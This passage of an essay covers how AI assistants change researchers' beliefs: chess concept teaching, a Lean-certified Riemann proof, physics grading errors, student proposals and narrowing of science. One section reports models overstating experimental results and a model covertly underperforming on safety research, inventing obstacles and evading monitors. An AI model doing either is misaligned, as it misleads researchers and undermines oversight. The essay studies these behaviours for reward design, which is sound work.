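(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

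The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses, the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, not seven. That is still decent evidence that the grandmasters improved, but not that the concepts caused it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for strange moves after a session with AlphaZero. Showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would test this. Schut and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the AI pupil but not on people.

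An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, so whether the grandmasters came to believe something true depends on whether AlphaZero was right. AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, so its choice is good evidence. But the scoring would count an equally good move as wrong. A plan that wins for AlphaZero could also be a bad choice for a person who can't follow it up as precisely. Having people play out the positions would help show whether AlphaZero's moves are better for them too.

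The new puzzles are a fair test of understanding because applying a concept to unfamiliar problems is one measure of model integration. In one position from the first phase, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice its queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

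But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognize something that nobody can name, which would make it hard to pass on. Other systems may have the same problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the center, inside another grandmaster-level chess program. These concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that account for the program's best play.

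### A proof that mathematicians trust but can't yet explain

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Move 37 was a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016, and Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of machine knowledge that people lacked. Nobody has yet taught mathematicians the ideas in the Riemann proof the way Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts.

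There are excellent reasons to believe the result, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the proof. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had failed.

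Suppose a mathematician gives any newly announced proof of the hypothesis a 1% chance of being right, and thinks a flawed proof would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing every check. If a proof passes them all, the odds that it is right go up by a factor of a million, and the mathematician's probability rises from 1% to 99.99%. Learning why the theorem is true could then hardly raise that probability further.

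Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and published the scripts so that others can too. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In a post quoted by Landymore, Alpöge had guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. They also released an edition of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable, so the shortest proof is apparently not the easiest to follow.

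People have started to work out how the proof fits together. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A long argument in number theory limits how large a weighted sum over the primes can get, in stretches of numbers as far out as one likes.
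2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum past that limit, so there are none.
3. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

The last two steps use well-understood mathematics, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft he wrote with the help of three AI systems, has a gap at that first step. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen further statements. It doesn't prove any of these outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them. Mathematicians can therefore already follow why the bound implies the hypothesis, but not yet why the bound holds.

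Mathematicians' own comments are consistent with this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician well known for his work with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao's argument that mathematics should put less emphasis on proving things first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Many mathematicians are eager for such explanation. On December 1, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

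### Is a certificate enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof because it gives them reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on trusting anyone. In principle, a reader can go through the proof alone and see that it works. They concede that mathematicians often trust each other's results outside their own specialties.

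The objection is right about understanding but less convincing about trust. Someone who reruns the checks relies on a few programs and a short statement that an expert can read, not on Alpöge's or Anthropic's word.

"Empty" also seems too strong, because a theorem can change other beliefs before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its answers were certain to be correct only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so the answers are now certain to be correct. Anyone who knows about the test can make this update from the certificate alone, though they can't judge from it whether the proof's method would work on a neighboring problem.

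If the reward measures only how accurately a reader judges the theorem, an assistant would get almost full marks for sending the certificate, because a reader who is 99.99% confident in the theorem earns it a log score of about −0.0001. Training would then not encourage the assistant to explain anything. To reward explanation, developers would have to score the reader's predictions on questions that the certificate doesn't answer, such as which related conjectures the method can settle.

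The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from earlier in November, came from a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, which found it on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). It shows that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

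People outside the field have to take both theorems on trust and find them about equally believable. A student who wants to know why the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true can now ask a person, but even experts are still waiting for an explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. An assistant would add to what the certificate provides if it could give them that explanation.

### When the experts' answer is wrong

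A computer can settle who is right in mathematics, but in most sciences the closest thing to a correct answer is an expert's, and experts make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

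Suppose there were four such answers, and a developer had used the experts' first verdicts as a training reward. The model would have scored 45 out of 50 instead of 49. On the four disputed problems, training would have rewarded the model for reproducing the expert's error and made the correct calculation less likely.

The harm this does depends on the kind of error. A dropped minus sign is hard to predict, so a model couldn't learn to copy it. But if many physicists use an approximation where it doesn't apply, the mistake is regular enough to learn. Training could then produce the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared. An accuracy reward based on the first verdicts would also make the model underconfident, teaching it to say 90% about answers that are right 98% of the time.

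The physicists seem to have changed their minds for good reasons, since a calculation can be checked line by line. A belief model trained only on their first reactions would have correctly predicted that they would reject the answer, but would have missed their later change of mind. An assistant rewarded for acceptance would then have learned not to offer the answer. Developers should therefore record both the first verdict and the one after a careful check, and train on the second.

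If experts recheck only the answers where the model disagrees with them, they will miss the errors they share with it. Rechecking a random sample of the answers on which both agree would give some idea of how common those shared errors are. For disputed answers, it would be safer to have another physicist redo the calculation without seeing the model's argument, because Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after training had made a model more convincing.

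### Reports that leave a false impression

An assistant that runs experiments is also the main source of information about how they went. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

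Epoch AI could tell because it already had the human method to compare them with. A researcher who delegates a new problem usually has no such method to compare with. If they read only the write-up, they would trust a claim that was false or at least inflated, and might build further work on it.

False pessimism is harder to notice. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the prompt presented it as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with signs of ethical doubt about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Monitors meant to catch the behavior mostly missed it.

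The lower completion rate might not mislead a researcher very much. Suppose a researcher thinks a safety technique has a 50% chance of working, and expects the model to succeed 16% of the time if the technique works. After one failure, they should lower that 50% only to 46%. If the real success rate is 10%, they should lower it to 47%.

But OpenAI's staff had also seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. Suppose the model reports an obstacle that would make the technique impossible, and the researcher thinks such reports are right nine times in ten. Their belief that the technique works falls to 0.1, and they will probably drop it, though it may well have worked. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. It would also have left the researcher's belief unchanged.

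In both cases, the false claims were about the assistant's own work, so a reviewer can check them by comparing the write-up with the logs of what the model ran, including the runs it abandoned. An accuracy reward could cover these claims too, and checking them wouldn't require waiting years for science to settle the answer.

### Student teams with and without AI

Most researchers use AI for more ordinary work than proving theorems. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 student teams who wrote one-page research proposals about machine learning and language processing, some with AI and others without it. Each team submitted a proposal and a revised version a week later, and human reviewers rated the proposals from 1 to 5.

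| Average overall rating | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| Teams without AI | 3.29 | 3.53 |

Averaged over both versions, the teams with AI were 0.04 points ahead, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 points behind to 0.40 ahead. Another week of work helped more clearly, adding 0.18 points. The comparison between teams with and without AI is weak because they addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so one group having easier questions could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

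Chen and colleagues also had AI models rate the proposals. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the AI-assisted ones 3.94 on average and the others 3.77, a statistically significant difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that an AI judge may favor AI-assisted work when people don't, but the direct test leaves this uncertain. GPT-4.1's preference was 0.14 points larger than the reviewers', with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.39, so the two preferences could be the same.

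There is firmer evidence that GPT-4.1 was an imperfect substitute for the reviewers. Its scores were closer to the reviewers' average than a typical reviewer's were, but it picked the same best proposal as the group in only 55% of cases, compared with 70% for individual reviewers. This comparison slightly favors the reviewers, since each one's own ratings count toward the average. Training an assistant requires knowing which of two proposals is better, and GPT-4.1 was worse at this than individual reviewers. A developer who checked only how close its scores were to the average would miss this and think the AI judge was better than a person.

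The ratings don't measure whether the students understood their own proposals. The text is also weak evidence of how they wrote them, since a classifier that predicted from the proposed methods whether a team had used AI was right only about two-thirds of the time. A supervisor would learn more about their understanding by asking the students what they expect to happen if they remove one part of the method.

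### Whether AI narrows science

Even if an assistant improves each researcher's work, it could lead too many researchers to work on the same things. In the largest study of this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a fall of about 5% in the range of topics scientists studied, and of 22% in how much they engaged with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research toward subjects with plenty of data.

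These are associations, and the scientists who adopt AI may be more ambitious or better funded to begin with. The study's definition of AI also includes decades of machine learning tools that analyze data but don't advise researchers. The results are therefore more a warning about AI assistants than a measurement of their effects.

Other evidence seems mixed. Chen and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI help can make individuals more creative but their collective work less diverse. They also cite a separate 2026 paper, whose first author is also named Chen, that links AI use to more novel and disruptive publications on average.

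These findings are compatible. Suppose 100 researchers each study a different, fairly conventional topic. An assistant then leads them all to more original topics, but 60 of them end up sharing 20 topics, while the other 40 each have their own. Every researcher's work is more novel, yet the number of topics has fallen from 100 to 60. Rewarding an assistant for the novelty of each suggestion wouldn't prevent this, so a developer would have to look at the whole set of suggestions it makes to different people.

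Narrowing also affects how much scientists should trust an apparent consensus. If ten laboratories independently find evidence for pathway A, the strength of their evidence multiplies. But if all ten believe in it because the same assistant summarized the same two positive runs, their agreement adds no evidence beyond those runs, and a newcomer who counts each laboratory as separate evidence will be far too confident.

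### Beliefs before and after advice

None of these studies both recorded how strongly researchers believed a scientific claim before and after reading an AI's advice and compared them with similar researchers who didn't read it. A developer would most need this kind of controlled evidence to train a belief model for scientists, but it seems to be scarce.

Chen and colleagues came fairly close, surveying students before and after the project. Their analysis of how views changed covers the students assigned to work with AI, at most 19 people. Afterwards, these students rated AI as more helpful than they had expected, but said it had saved less time than expected, and they were slightly less confident about fitting it into their research. Their trust in the assistant therefore changed in more than one direction as they used it. But the survey asked about AI in general, not about any claim in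 the proposals. Schut and colleagues measured what people could do before and after, which is better evidence of understanding than a rating, but they had no comparison group.

The Riemann proof is a good opportunity to do both, using the same kind of comparison as the test of model integration. Half of a group of number theorists would read only the certificate, and the other half would also read a guide like Rubinstein's. Before and after reading, they would all predict, for example, whether the method extends to other functions or which of its steps someone will shorten. The study would have to start soon, because the questions are useful only while their answers are unknown.
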